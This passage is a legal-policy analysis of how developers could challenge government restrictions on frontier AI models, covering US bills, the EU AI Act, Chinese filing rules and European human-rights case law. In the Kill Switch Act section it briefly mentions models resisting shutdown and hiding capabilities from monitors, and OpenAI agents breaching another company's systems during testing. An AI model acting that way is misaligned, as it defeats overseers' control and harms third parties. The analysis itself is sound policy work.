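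Section 8 would also be the only route by which a federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Action by any other route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue over it immediately. It is uncertain whether this would have stopped the letter to Anthropic. David Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon sounds like a claim of catastrophic risk, but the letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Commerce could argue that this is a separate ground. Because the bill covers action taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of catastrophic risk, a judge would have to examine the government's actual reasons as well as the stated one.

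Anthropic's main factual argument in June, that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, would also be hard to sustain. The bill's definition covers help with a weapon "that is not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for information the public can already get applies only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, so getting the same answer from GPT-5.5 would not satisfy it. A reviewer would have to decide how the two provisions fit together before the comparison between the models mattered.

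### Licences for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act contains a licensing scheme for assessors, not for models. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these private bodies, with advice from expert panels.

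The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence after making certain findings. One is that models the organisation verified do not achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", unless the organisation shows that it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer failed to carry them out. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the finding requires a policy judgement. A challenge to it could therefore involve policy as well as facts, even though revocation is mandatory once the finding is made.

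Neither the rulemaking section nor the licensing section has a clause on challenging a refused or revoked licence. The special court rules in section 8 cover only emergency orders. An organisation that lost its licence would therefore have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. That Act provides arbitrary-and-capricious review and normally requires an agency to warn a licence holder and give it a chance to comply before revoking the licence.

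A developer has even less recourse against a bad assessment. It can send the verification organisation a written account of the fixes it plans, but the same organisation then gives an opinion on whether they are adequate. If the organisation concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The hearing on a provisional order may be the developer's first chance to contest that conclusion before someone other than the organisation.

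### Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, emergency power to order a company to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and concealment of a capability from a monitoring system.

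These are past events, whereas the FRONTIER Act depends on a forecast. That should make the Kill Switch Act's trigger easier to review, although proving that a model concealed a capability could be very hard. But the bill provides much weaker review. The company has 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and the request does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request counts as refused, so a company may lose without receiving a reason.

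The company can then petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the original order. The bill states no standard of review, so the court would presumably apply the usual arbitrary-and-capricious test. It would base its review on the agency's record. If the Secretary has let the five days pass, that record might contain little more than the order, the company's petition and a report to Congress. The court could send the matter back for a proper explanation, but the bill places no burden of proof on the Secretary and gives the company no right to see the evidence. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and imposes no duty to lift one.

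The definition of an incident might provide the best ground for a challenge. It excludes anything that occurs during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its faults. OpenAI disclosed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during testing of this kind. The model was also unreleased, and the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. If the Secretary had ordered a shutdown over that breach, OpenAI could have argued that the law did not apply, even though its agents had broken into another company's systems.

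### Bills that would control release in advance

In December 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would have required a developer to test its model with a government-designed evaluation and submit the results before release. An Under Secretary for AI safety could then have prohibited release if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that were not sufficiently mitigated.

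The developer would have received an explanation and could have asked the Under Secretary for a second review, with new material. It could also have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have had 90 days to "confirm or change" the decision as the Secretary considered appropriate. Of the American bills, this one comes closest to merits review, because the appeal goes to a different person with full power to replace the decision. But the Secretary is the Under Secretary's superior and belongs to the same administration. The bill has no clause on court review, so the ordinary rules would have applied, and no clause lifting a prohibition during an appeal. It lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the bill was introduced.

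The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require developers to submit powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If a model must be tested but no official has to approve it, a developer that disputes a damaging result may have no refusal to appeal.

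*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two of the newest proposals, which appeared around the start of December and go further than earlier ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation set limits on how fast a company's models may gain capabilities.

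The form of review matters more under a law like the MONITOR Act, where release needs approval, than under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. An emergency order under section 8 expires, so delay in the review eventually favours the developer. Where release needs approval, delay keeps the model off the market, so it would matter much more whether the reviewer could grant the approval itself. Any reviewer would find it harder to replace a limit on the speed of capability gains, since the right speed is mostly a question of policy.

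None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, listed no action between the bill's referral to committee on 23 July and early September. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, although Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stronger laws. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte, who led the original version with her, has not formally joined the revision.

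Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in frontier model safety but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

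### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. After release, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider, the Act's term for the developer, comply with its legal duties or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. These enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

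Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to carry out a requested measure, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer would usually have a chance to comment before the Commission acted, and the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with it first. But the Act creates no appeal body between the Commission and the courts. A developer whose model has been designated as posing systemic risk can ask the Commission to reassess its designation, but only after six months and for new reasons.

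The developer has two months to bring an action for annulment in the General Court, the EU's lower court. The grounds are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or other law, and misuse of powers. On complex technical assessments, the court checks whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, but it does not substitute its own assessment for the Commission's. If the court annuls the measure, the Commission has to act on the judgment and may adopt a new measure. The measure stays in force during the action unless the court suspends it.

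EU courts can annul only binding acts, so the Commission could argue that a request cannot be challenged because it is merely a step towards a fine. The argument seems weak because disobeying a request carries a penalty, but the Act does not settle the question. EU courts generally treat a decision as final against a company that failed to challenge it in time, so if a recall request counts as a decision, a developer that waits for the fine before suing may no longer be able to dispute the recall.

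The court can review the fine itself much more fully. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so the judges can use their own judgement to cancel, reduce or increase it. For example, they could decide that a developer's mistake was less serious than the Commission thought and halve the fine. But they could not use that power to rewrite the conditions for the model's return to the market.

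### Filing and reconsideration in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the system through its national and provincial offices. In practice, a provider needs to complete the filing before a public launch, so the filing works much like a licence. The measures give users a right to complain about a service but include no way for a provider to appeal if its filing fails.

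The provider would have to rely on the Administrative Reconsideration Law, a general statute for challenging official decisions within the executive. The 2023 revision took effect on 1 January 2024. Reviewers consider whether a decision was both lawful and appropriate, and the agency must prove both. If a reviewer finds a decision lawful but inappropriate in content, they can change it. Formally, this is merits review, similar to the appeal to the Secretary in the lapsed S. 5616.

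The weakness of administrative reconsideration in China is that the reviewer may not be independent. Local governments generally hear challenges to their own departments' decisions, so a provincial government might review a refusal by its cyberspace office. Central government departments hear challenges to their own decisions, so the Cyberspace Administration of China would review its own refusal if it counts as such a department. It is also a Communist Party office, which makes it less clear how the law's categories apply. Governments must set up reconsideration committees that include outside experts, but those committees only advise.

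A decision normally stays in force during reconsideration, though the reviewer can suspend it. A provider that loses can usually go to court, where judges examine legality and can revoke a decision that is clearly inappropriate. If a central department made the decision, the provider can instead ask the State Council, China's cabinet, for a final ruling.

| Decision | Review within the executive | Burden in that review | Court review | Effect while under challenge |
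|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Secretary of Commerce, who issued it | Secretary must show adequate evidence | After a final order, arbitrary and capricious | Continues unless the Secretary or court suspends it |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | Secretary of Homeland Security, who issued it | Not stated | D.C. Circuit, no standard stated | Continues during reconsideration |
| S. 5616 ban on release | Under Secretary again, or the Secretary of Commerce | Not stated | No clause, so ordinary rules | Continues, with no stay clause |
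| EU measure restricting a model | No separate appeal | None | Legality | Continues unless the court suspends it |
| EU fine | No separate appeal | None | Court can set its own amount | Payable unless the court suspends it |
| Chinese filing refusal | Provincial government or the regulator itself | Regulator must justify the decision | Mainly legality | Continues, with exceptions |

Lawmakers have good reason to treat fines differently from restrictions. If a court sets a fine too low, the public loses some money and perhaps some deterrence, but a later judgment may not be able to undo the harm from wrongly returning a dangerous model to the market. However, a few months off the market could cost a developer more than the largest fine, and under the EU Act the developer gets the fuller review only for the fine.

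## The view that judicial review is enough

Most of these laws and bills give a developer judicial review at best, and many administrative lawyers would defend that choice. They would argue that an accountable official should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A court should then check that the decision was lawful, reasoned and fair, but nobody should remake it.

### The case for leaving the choice with officials

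Their main argument is that someone accountable to legislators and voters should decide how much risk to accept. In the invented case, the regulator refused any model that would let more than one novice in four complete a hazardous laboratory task. Another country might accept one in three or insist on one in ten, and no experiment could show that its limit was wrong. If a minister sets the limit too high and people die, legislators can question the minister and voters can remove the government, but they cannot hold a tribunal member who approved the model accountable in these ways.

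Lord Hoffmann gave a well-known version of this argument in *R (Alconbury Developments Ltd) v Secretary of State* (2001), a group of English planning cases decided by the House of Lords. He contrasted planning with taxation, where Parliament can write general rules about who owes tax and independent tribunals can apply them to each taxpayer. Parliament cannot write a rule that settles in advance where every road should go, so it leaves those decisions to ministers or councils who answer to voters. *Power to call in is administrative in nature*, a summary of the case, describes the minister's power as "delegated by the people as a whole".

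Defenders of judicial review also argue that regulators have more relevant expertise than tribunals. Deciding whether a model will help someone build a weapon next year requires a prediction, and a regulator that has tested dozens of models should usually predict better than a judge who sees one. If a tribunal hears rival experts for two weeks and then prefers the developer's forecast, it may have replaced a specialist's prediction with a generalist's.

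A second full decision also takes time. The regulator's scientists would have to give evidence about an old model when they could be testing new ones, and a developer with a large legal budget might treat the regulator's process as a rehearsal for the tribunal. The British Parliament accepted similar arguments when it limited telecoms appeals to judicial review principles.

Judicial review can also be more searching than its formal limits suggest. Judge Lin tested the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic against what its officials had said, without deciding whether the military should use Claude. Someone who thinks judicial review is enough does not have to defend the export-control letter of June 2026, because the export statute excludes most of the review that the argument relies on.

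### How an American court would review a refusal

The leading case on reasoned explanation is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the US road safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It had learned that manufacturers planned to fit almost all cars with automatic belts, most of which owners could detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary. The agency could have addressed its concern about detachable belts by requiring airbags, but it had not considered doing so.

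*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of AI regulation, sets out the errors that the Court listed. An agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake from the airbag case. If it refused a model outright because of cyber risks, without considering release to vetted customers only, a judge would probably want to know why. That option is realistic, since the Commerce Department allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 two weeks after its first letter. If the regulator had approved a rival model with similar abilities, it would also have to explain why it treated the two differently. The judge would consider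 only the reasons the regulator gave when it refused the model, so its lawyers could not defend the decision with better ones later.

However, winning such a case does not produce an approval. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *State Farm*, the question of airbags went back to the Department of Transportation, which issued a new rule in July 1984, about a year later. A frontier model's commercial life may be shorter than that.

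Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Court had decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which is much more favourable to regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume, when considering a new reactor, that permanently buried waste would release no radioactivity. Nobody knew whether this was true, since no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the assumption, saying that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. It repeated this in 2025 in a case about a railway in Utah.

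The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty in its prediction and used cautious estimates elsewhere in the same calculation. A regulator that refused a model because a laboratory trial might understate the real-world danger would get similar latitude if it admitted the doubt and explained why it chose caution. But the Court distinguished scientific predictions from simple findings of fact, so *Baltimore Gas* would be little help to a regulator in a dispute about whether its staff had tested the right version of the model.

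Courts give the agency no such latitude on questions of law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. As Mark and Scher explain, judges can still find an agency's reading persuasive if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, but they no longer have to accept it.

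If the regulator refused to license a model, a judge would therefore decide whether a retrained version of an approved model counts as a new model that needs its own licence. The judge would have less to decide if the statute required the regulator to refuse models with an "unreasonable" level of risk. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can use flexible words like this to give an agency discretion. The court then sets the limits of that discretion and checks the agency's reasoning within them. The drafters of a licensing law can therefore choose how much of a refusal the judge controls by using an exact definition or a broad one.

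The developer in the invented case argued that the 30% success rate was too high because the regulator's "novices" had laboratory training. Under *State Farm*, the regulator must answer that objection. It might reply that real attackers often have some training, so its participants were realistic. The reply is sensible, and after *Baltimore Gas* a judge would very likely accept it, even if the judge thought the developer had run the better test.

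### Article 6 and "full jurisdiction"

This view has been tested in law mainly in Europe. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal in disputes about their "civil rights and obligations". A minister who makes a policy and then decides a case under it is not an independent tribunal, but Article 6 allows officials to decide first as long as the person can then go to a court with "full jurisdiction".

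"Full jurisdiction" under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires less than a complete rehearing. In *Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights explained that "sufficient review" is enough, and that Article 6 does not in principle guarantee a court that can substitute its own opinion for the official's. Whether review is sufficient depends on the subject of the decision (especially whether it required expertise or discretion), how fairly the official reached it, and what the parties were disputing.

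This approach owes much to *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995). A planning inspector had upheld an order against Mr Bryan over buildings he had put up without permission. The inspector did not look independent, because the government could take the case away from him at any time. The High Court could hear an appeal only on points of law. The Strasbourg court still found the High Court's review sufficient, because planning was a specialised field, the inspector had held something close to a trial, and Mr Bryan was no longer disputing the facts by the time he reached the High Court.

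*Alconbury* was a hard case for this arrangement because the minister made national planning policy and could also take over individual planning cases and decide them himself. One of the disputes concerned an airfield that belonged to the Ministry of Defence, so the government also had an interest as landowner. In December 2000 the High Court held that the same minister could not do both. Five months later the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. The judges thought it acceptable, even desirable, for an official who answered to Parliament to make these decisions, because they depended so heavily on policy and the public interest.

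Lord Slynn treated judicial review as more than a bare check on legality. In a passage that the European Court of Human Rights quoted in *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), he said that a court could intervene if the minister considered irrelevant matters, ignored relevant ones, reached a perverse decision or denied someone a fair chance to present evidence. The court could also quash a decision based on a misunderstanding of an established and relevant fact. Where human rights were at stake, it could ask whether the decision was proportionate.

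*Alconbury* is the strongest authority for letting a minister set the acceptable level of AI risk and then apply it to particular models. But the minister's decisions in that case normally followed a public inquiry, at which an inspector heard the people affected, and the House of Lords relied on the inquiry together with judicial review. Anthropic, by contrast, had ninety minutes to comply with a letter, and no inspector had heard its side. A government that copied the minister's role without the inquiry would have a much weaker case that judicial review is enough.

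### When the facts are in dispute

The House of Lords returned to the question in *Runa Begum v. Tower Hamlets* (2003). Ms Begum had turned down a council flat because, she said, the estate was known for drugs and crime and a friend of her former husband lived nearby. The council officer who reviewed her complaint found no serious problem. Her lawyers argued that *Alconbury* concerned policy, whereas a dispute about facts needed an independent fact-finder. The Lords again held that judicial review was enough. Lord Bingham described the factual questions as "only staging posts on the way to the much broader judgments" about local conditions and the other housing available.

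Lord Hoffmann went further in the same case. He thought independent judges must decide whether someone has broken the criminal law or infringed another person's private rights, even if officials could do it more cheaply. But he thought Parliament could take efficiency into account for the facts that officials find when they run a regulatory scheme, such as licensing. His argument did not rest on accountability to voters, which he said the case did not raise, so it could also apply to an unelected AI regulator.

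Tiga Tsfayo's dispute was much simpler. She had come to London from Ethiopia as an asylum seeker, spoke poor English and missed the deadline to renew her housing benefit. The council restored the benefit but refused to backdate it, which cost her £860. To get it backdated, she had to show "good cause" for claiming late. A review board rejected her explanation, reasoning that she must have received some letter about the council tax she owed, although nobody produced one.

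The board consisted of three councillors from the council that had refused Ms Tsfayo's claim. Central government normally refunded 95% of the council's spending on housing benefit, but only 50% when a late claimant had good cause. If the board had believed Ms Tsfayo, the council would have had to pay about half the money itself. The High Court refused to intervene because the decision was not irrational.

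The Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 6. According to Landmark Chambers' *Tsfayo v United Kingdom*, it distinguished *Bryan* and *Runa Begum* because those cases required professional knowledge and discretion in pursuing wider policy aims. Ms Tsfayo's board only had to decide "a simple question of fact". Its members were also connected to the other side, and the High Court could not rehear the evidence. Judicial review therefore could not cure the board's lack of independence.

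Even after *Tsfayo*, some plain factual disputes can be decided without an independent fact-finder. Fazia Ali, a homeless applicant in Birmingham, said she had never received letters warning her of the consequences of refusing the council's offer of housing. The council's officer did not believe her. In *Tomlinson and others (FC) v Birmingham City Council* (2010), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the judge hearing an appeal in such a case may not make fresh findings of fact and must accept the officer's view of who was telling the truth. Local Government Lawyer reported that the court regarded the letters as one of several linked questions. In 2015 the Strasbourg court also found the review sufficient, even though the question about the letters was as simple as the one in *Tsfayo*.

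The standard rises when officials punish someone. In *A. Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the Italian competition authority had fined a company €6 million for fixing the prices of diabetes tests. The Strasbourg court treated the fine as criminal under Article 6, but still allowed an administrative authority to impose it. The company lost because the Italian courts had done considerably more than check for irrationality. They had examined the evidence and the authority's technical assessments, and they had the power to change the fine.

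*Ramos Nunes* involved a penalty without a criminal charge. Portugal's High Council of the Judiciary disciplined a judge for, among other things, calling a judicial inspector a "liar" and asking an investigator not to bring proceedings against her witness. She denied both. The Council considered the case on paper and in private. On appeal, the Supreme Court said it could correct only gross and flagrant errors of fact, and it refused her a public hearing. She was suspended for 240 days and served 100 of them.

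The European Court of Human Rights found a breach. It accepted that the Council had an important constitutional role and some discretion, but deciding what the judge had said in two conversations required no specialist knowledge. The outcome depended on what she had said, and the consequences for her career were severe. The Supreme Court should have examined the facts more thoroughly and given her a chance to tell her side in person.

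### Disputes over a model's test results

These cases show fairly clearly that judicial review is enough if the decision depends mainly on policy or expert evaluation and the official followed a fair procedure. It may not be enough if the result depends on an ordinary fact that the court cannot examine, particularly if the fact-finder has a connection to one side or the decision is a punishment. A dispute about a model's tests could fall into either category, depending on what the developer disputes. The answers in the table below are inferences, because no court has applied Article 6 to an AI model.

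| What the parties dispute | Type of question | Is judicial review probably sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a 25% success rate is too dangerous | Policy | Yes |
| Whether success in the laboratory predicts real attacks | Expert forecast | Yes |
| Whether people with a year's laboratory training are novices | Expert evaluation of agreed facts | Yes |
| Whether the testers switched off the model's safeguards by mistake | Ordinary fact | Perhaps not, if the refusal depended on it |
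| Whether the developer deserves to lose its licence for hiding a failed test | Ordinary fact and a penalty | No |

Most arguments about AI tests are likely to resemble the first three, because developers and regulators usually agree on what the model produced and disagree about what it means. The mistake over safeguards is different because it might depend on whether to believe the regulator's own tester, as Ms Tsfayo's claim depended on whether to believe her. Even then, *Fazia Ali* suggests that review would be sufficient if the test was only one of several reasons for the refusal.

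The wording of the licensing law could change these answers. If the law tells the regulator to weigh a model's dangers against its benefits, the test result is one of Lord Bingham's staging posts on the way to a broader judgement. If the law requires refusal whenever more than 25% of novices succeed, that result alone decides the case. The scheme then looks more like Lord Hoffmann's example of taxation, in which Parliament makes the rule and an independent tribunal applies it. An exact threshold would make the law more predictable for developers, but it would weaken the claim that judicial review is enough.

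A legislature can also err by limiting what courts can examine. Bulgaria's central bank withdrew Capital Bank's licence on the ground that the bank was insolvent, and the courts treated that finding as binding when they ordered its liquidation. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights because no court had independently examined whether the bank was insolvent. A law that made a government laboratory's evaluation of a model conclusive in court would have the same fault.

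Not all scholars read the case law as favouring restraint on technical questions. *'Full Jurisdiction' Under Article 6 ECHR*, an article in *European Public Law*, argues that the Strasbourg Court generally requires a domestic court to be able to substitute its own view in criminal cases and cases involving complex technical assessments. It finds the Strasbourg Court more lenient about discretion and policy, and considers the case law inconsistent. If the article is right about technical assessments, the answer in the second and third rows of the table should be "perhaps not". However, in *Ramos Nunes* the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg Court's most senior formation, treated the need for specialist knowledge as a reason for a court to hold back. *Menarini* may explain part of the disagreement, since it involved both technical economics and a penalty.

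### Whether Article 6 covers a model licence

A developer would first have to show that a refusal affects a "civil right". The Strasbourg court has interpreted that term broadly in cases about businesses and professions. In *König v. Germany* (1978), it applied Article 6 to a doctor who had lost his permission to practise and to run a clinic. A developer whose licence the government withdrew would be in a similar position. A developer that had never held a licence would have a weaker argument, especially if the law gave the regulator wide discretion to refuse, because it might have only a hope of getting permission rather than a right to it.

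British and European judges have disagreed about how much discretion takes a decision outside Article 6. The UK Supreme Court held that the duty to house Ms Ali was too imprecise to create a civil right, but the European Court of Human Rights held that it did create one. Public Law for Everyone's *Ali v United Kingdom* (2016) explains that the European court has largely stopped asking how much discretion officials had in deciding whether someone was entitled to a benefit. It still considers their discretion over what the person receives, though less strictly than the British judges did. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court declined to abandon its position.

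The disagreement may matter less in practice than it appears. Cornerstone Barristers' *Reach of Article 6 in Civil Litigation* (2026) quotes a judge who did not decide the point because he was not persuaded that Article 6, even if it applied, would give more protection than the ordinary English duty of fairness. His reasoning is less reassuring in a dispute like Ms Tsfayo's, where the procedure was tolerably fair and the problem was who found the facts.

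The Convention binds only the 46 members of the Council of Europe, so it would not help Anthropic against the US Commerce Department, though an American company could rely on it against a European government. It also sets only a minimum, so a legislature designing an AI licence is free to offer more. *Alconbury* shows that a democracy may leave its minister's planning decisions to judicial review without violating human rights, but it does not show that this makes planning decisions better.

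### American proposals for judicial review with safeguards

Mark and Scher analyse licensing under American free-speech law. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model and the text that people create with it, but not the model's weights. If courts agree that a release involves speech, a licence requirement is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. They argue that a licensing scheme can still be constitutional if it has clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

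These safeguards come from disputes unrelated to AI. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a civil rights minister had led a march in Alabama without the required permit. The law let officials refuse permits for reasons as vague as public welfare or morals, and the Supreme Court said that a licensing law must give officials narrow and definite standards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court struck down the scheme because the owner had to challenge a refusal in court, with no guarantee of a quick answer. It held that the censor must promptly either license the film or go to court and prove that it is unprotected expression.

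*Freedman* gives the applicant more than ordinary judicial review. A developer who challenges a refusal as arbitrary and capricious has to show what is wrong with it, whereas under *Freedman* the government has to persuade the judge that the restriction is justified, so the judge comes close to making the decision. If Congress applied the full *Freedman* rule to AI models, that would depart from the idea that courts should leave the choice to officials.

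The Constitution probably does not require so much. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion required prompt decisions and prompt judicial review but did not make the city go to court and prove its case. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) held that a permit scheme does not need the *Freedman* procedures if it takes no account of what people say. Mark and Scher recognise that an AI scheme might qualify for this exception if it tested for dangerous behaviour. The exception is harder to apply to a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon, because the regulator has to look at the content of the answers.

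The burden of proof that Mark and Scher propose also conflicts with the type of scheme they have in mind. They want the government to justify each denial, yet they describe approval regulation as requiring companies to demonstrate that their models are safe, as *Certified Safe* does. In the invented case, the burden of proof alone would decide who wins. A statute could combine the two approaches by requiring the developer to produce specified evidence and the regulator to prove in court that the evidence fell short of a published standard. But it would still need a rule for who wins when the tests are inconclusive.

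Mark and Scher distinguish between refusing a new licence and withdrawing an existing one. Constitutional due process protects established entitlements, and in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) the Supreme Court held that a lecturer on a one-year contract had no entitlement to another year. A developer with an indefinite licence would have more protection than one whose licence was about to expire, so Mark and Scher suggest that licences should lapse unless renewed on time.

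The government might have to hold a hearing before withdrawing a current licence. Mark and Scher rely on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover the damage. The Court required the state to consider first whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as the Court allowed a century ago when Chicago seized spoiled food. Mark and Scher expect courts to extend that rule to a dangerous model if the government has evidence of an impending emergency.

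Mark and Scher want much less procedure when the regulator makes its general rules. They would have Congress exempt AI licensing from both White House review and public comment, because the models would change faster than the rules. White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 days after it, and the comment period itself usually lasts 30 to 60 days. The exemptions would weaken the argument from accountability, because if officials set the acceptable level of risk without asking the public, a judge in a later lawsuit might be the first outsider to examine it.

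In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, starts from a distrust of the officials. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a clear but temporary power to impose such restrictions. Every restriction would be subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and access to the courts, and possibly to an override by Congress, "regardless of the authority used". Applying these conditions to every authority would close the gap in export law that prevented ordinary review of the letter to Anthropic.

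An override by Congress would suit those who regard acceptable risk as a political choice, since elected politicians would correct the decision. Disclosure matters more for the abuses the Center fears. It imagines an administration secretly approving early access to a new model for the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. Judges can set aside decisions like these, but only if someone finds out and sues.

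The Center does not specify how closely courts should examine the technical case for a restriction. Under the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious standard, a developer with good evidence of favouritism could win, but it would usually lose against an honest regulator that had explained its decision properly, even if the regulator had relied on the worse of two plausible tests.

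## The view that an independent tribunal should decide the case again

If a regulator refuses a developer's application by relying on the worse of two plausible tests, but acts honestly and explains its choice well, it will usually win in court. Supporters of merits review think the developer should still have a remedy. They want an independent tribunal to hear the evidence and decide the case again.

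### The case for a second decision-maker

Supporters point out that a decision can be lawful and rational but still wrong. In the invented case, a tribunal that believed the developer's figure could act on it, but a judge probably could not.

Supporters also doubt that the regulator can recognize its own mistakes. It chose the 25% limit, designed the laboratory task and recruited the participants, and it may have spent months negotiating safeguards with the developer. When the developer complains that the participants were not novices, the staff have to judge an experiment they planned themselves. Even honest staff can find the complaint weak because they settled the point before the trial began. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act puts the Commerce Secretary in this position by having the Secretary decide whether the evidence supports the Secretary's own order.

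Their third argument is that a tribunal can reduce delay by granting the licence itself. When a court sends a refusal back to the regulator, the regulator may take months to reach the same result for better reasons.

People who want strict licensing can hold this view too. Blayden (2021), in *Seeing the new administrative law in a green light*, uses a distinction that the legal scholars Carol Harlow and Richard Rawlings drew in 1984. "Red light" lawyers distrust the interventionist state and look to the courts to restrain it. "Green light" lawyers welcome much of what the state does and doubt that courts are always the best way to control it. Blayden places the Australian reforms of the 1970s closer to the green light view, because their designers accepted officials' need for wide powers and wanted better ways to correct the errors that would follow.

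The case for merits review of decisions on AI models relies on analogy, mostly with Australian licensing. American complaints about the events of 2026 show demand for some kind of review. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that the White House could restrict models with "no mechanism or recourse" for others to question its decisions. This objection was overstated for procurement, where Judge Lin later ruled for Anthropic, but nearly accurate for the export-control letter. Londoño does not propose a merits tribunal. He considers approving AI models the way drugs are approved deeply flawed, though better than the present arrangement because it provides technical grounds, public reasons and a chance to appeal.

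### Why Australia uses tribunals

Australia had dozens of review bodies before it had a general one. In 1967 Gough Whitlam, the future prime minister, counted 46 Acts that gave rights of appeal to 46 categories of board, tribunal, committee and court. He complained that these bodies seldom sat in public or published reasons (Hespe 2024, *Background and history of administrative review*).

In October 1968 the Australian government set up a committee under Sir John Kerr, a judge, to consider how the courts should review federal decisions. The Kerr Committee reported in August 1971 that it could not sensibly answer that question by looking at courts alone. Someone who objects to an official decision generally thinks the official got the facts or the merits wrong, and simpler court procedures would not address that complaint. The High Court of Australia's *Shi v Migration Agents Registration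 Authority* (2008) quotes the committee's remark that review on the merits is "usually what the aggrieved citizen is seeking".

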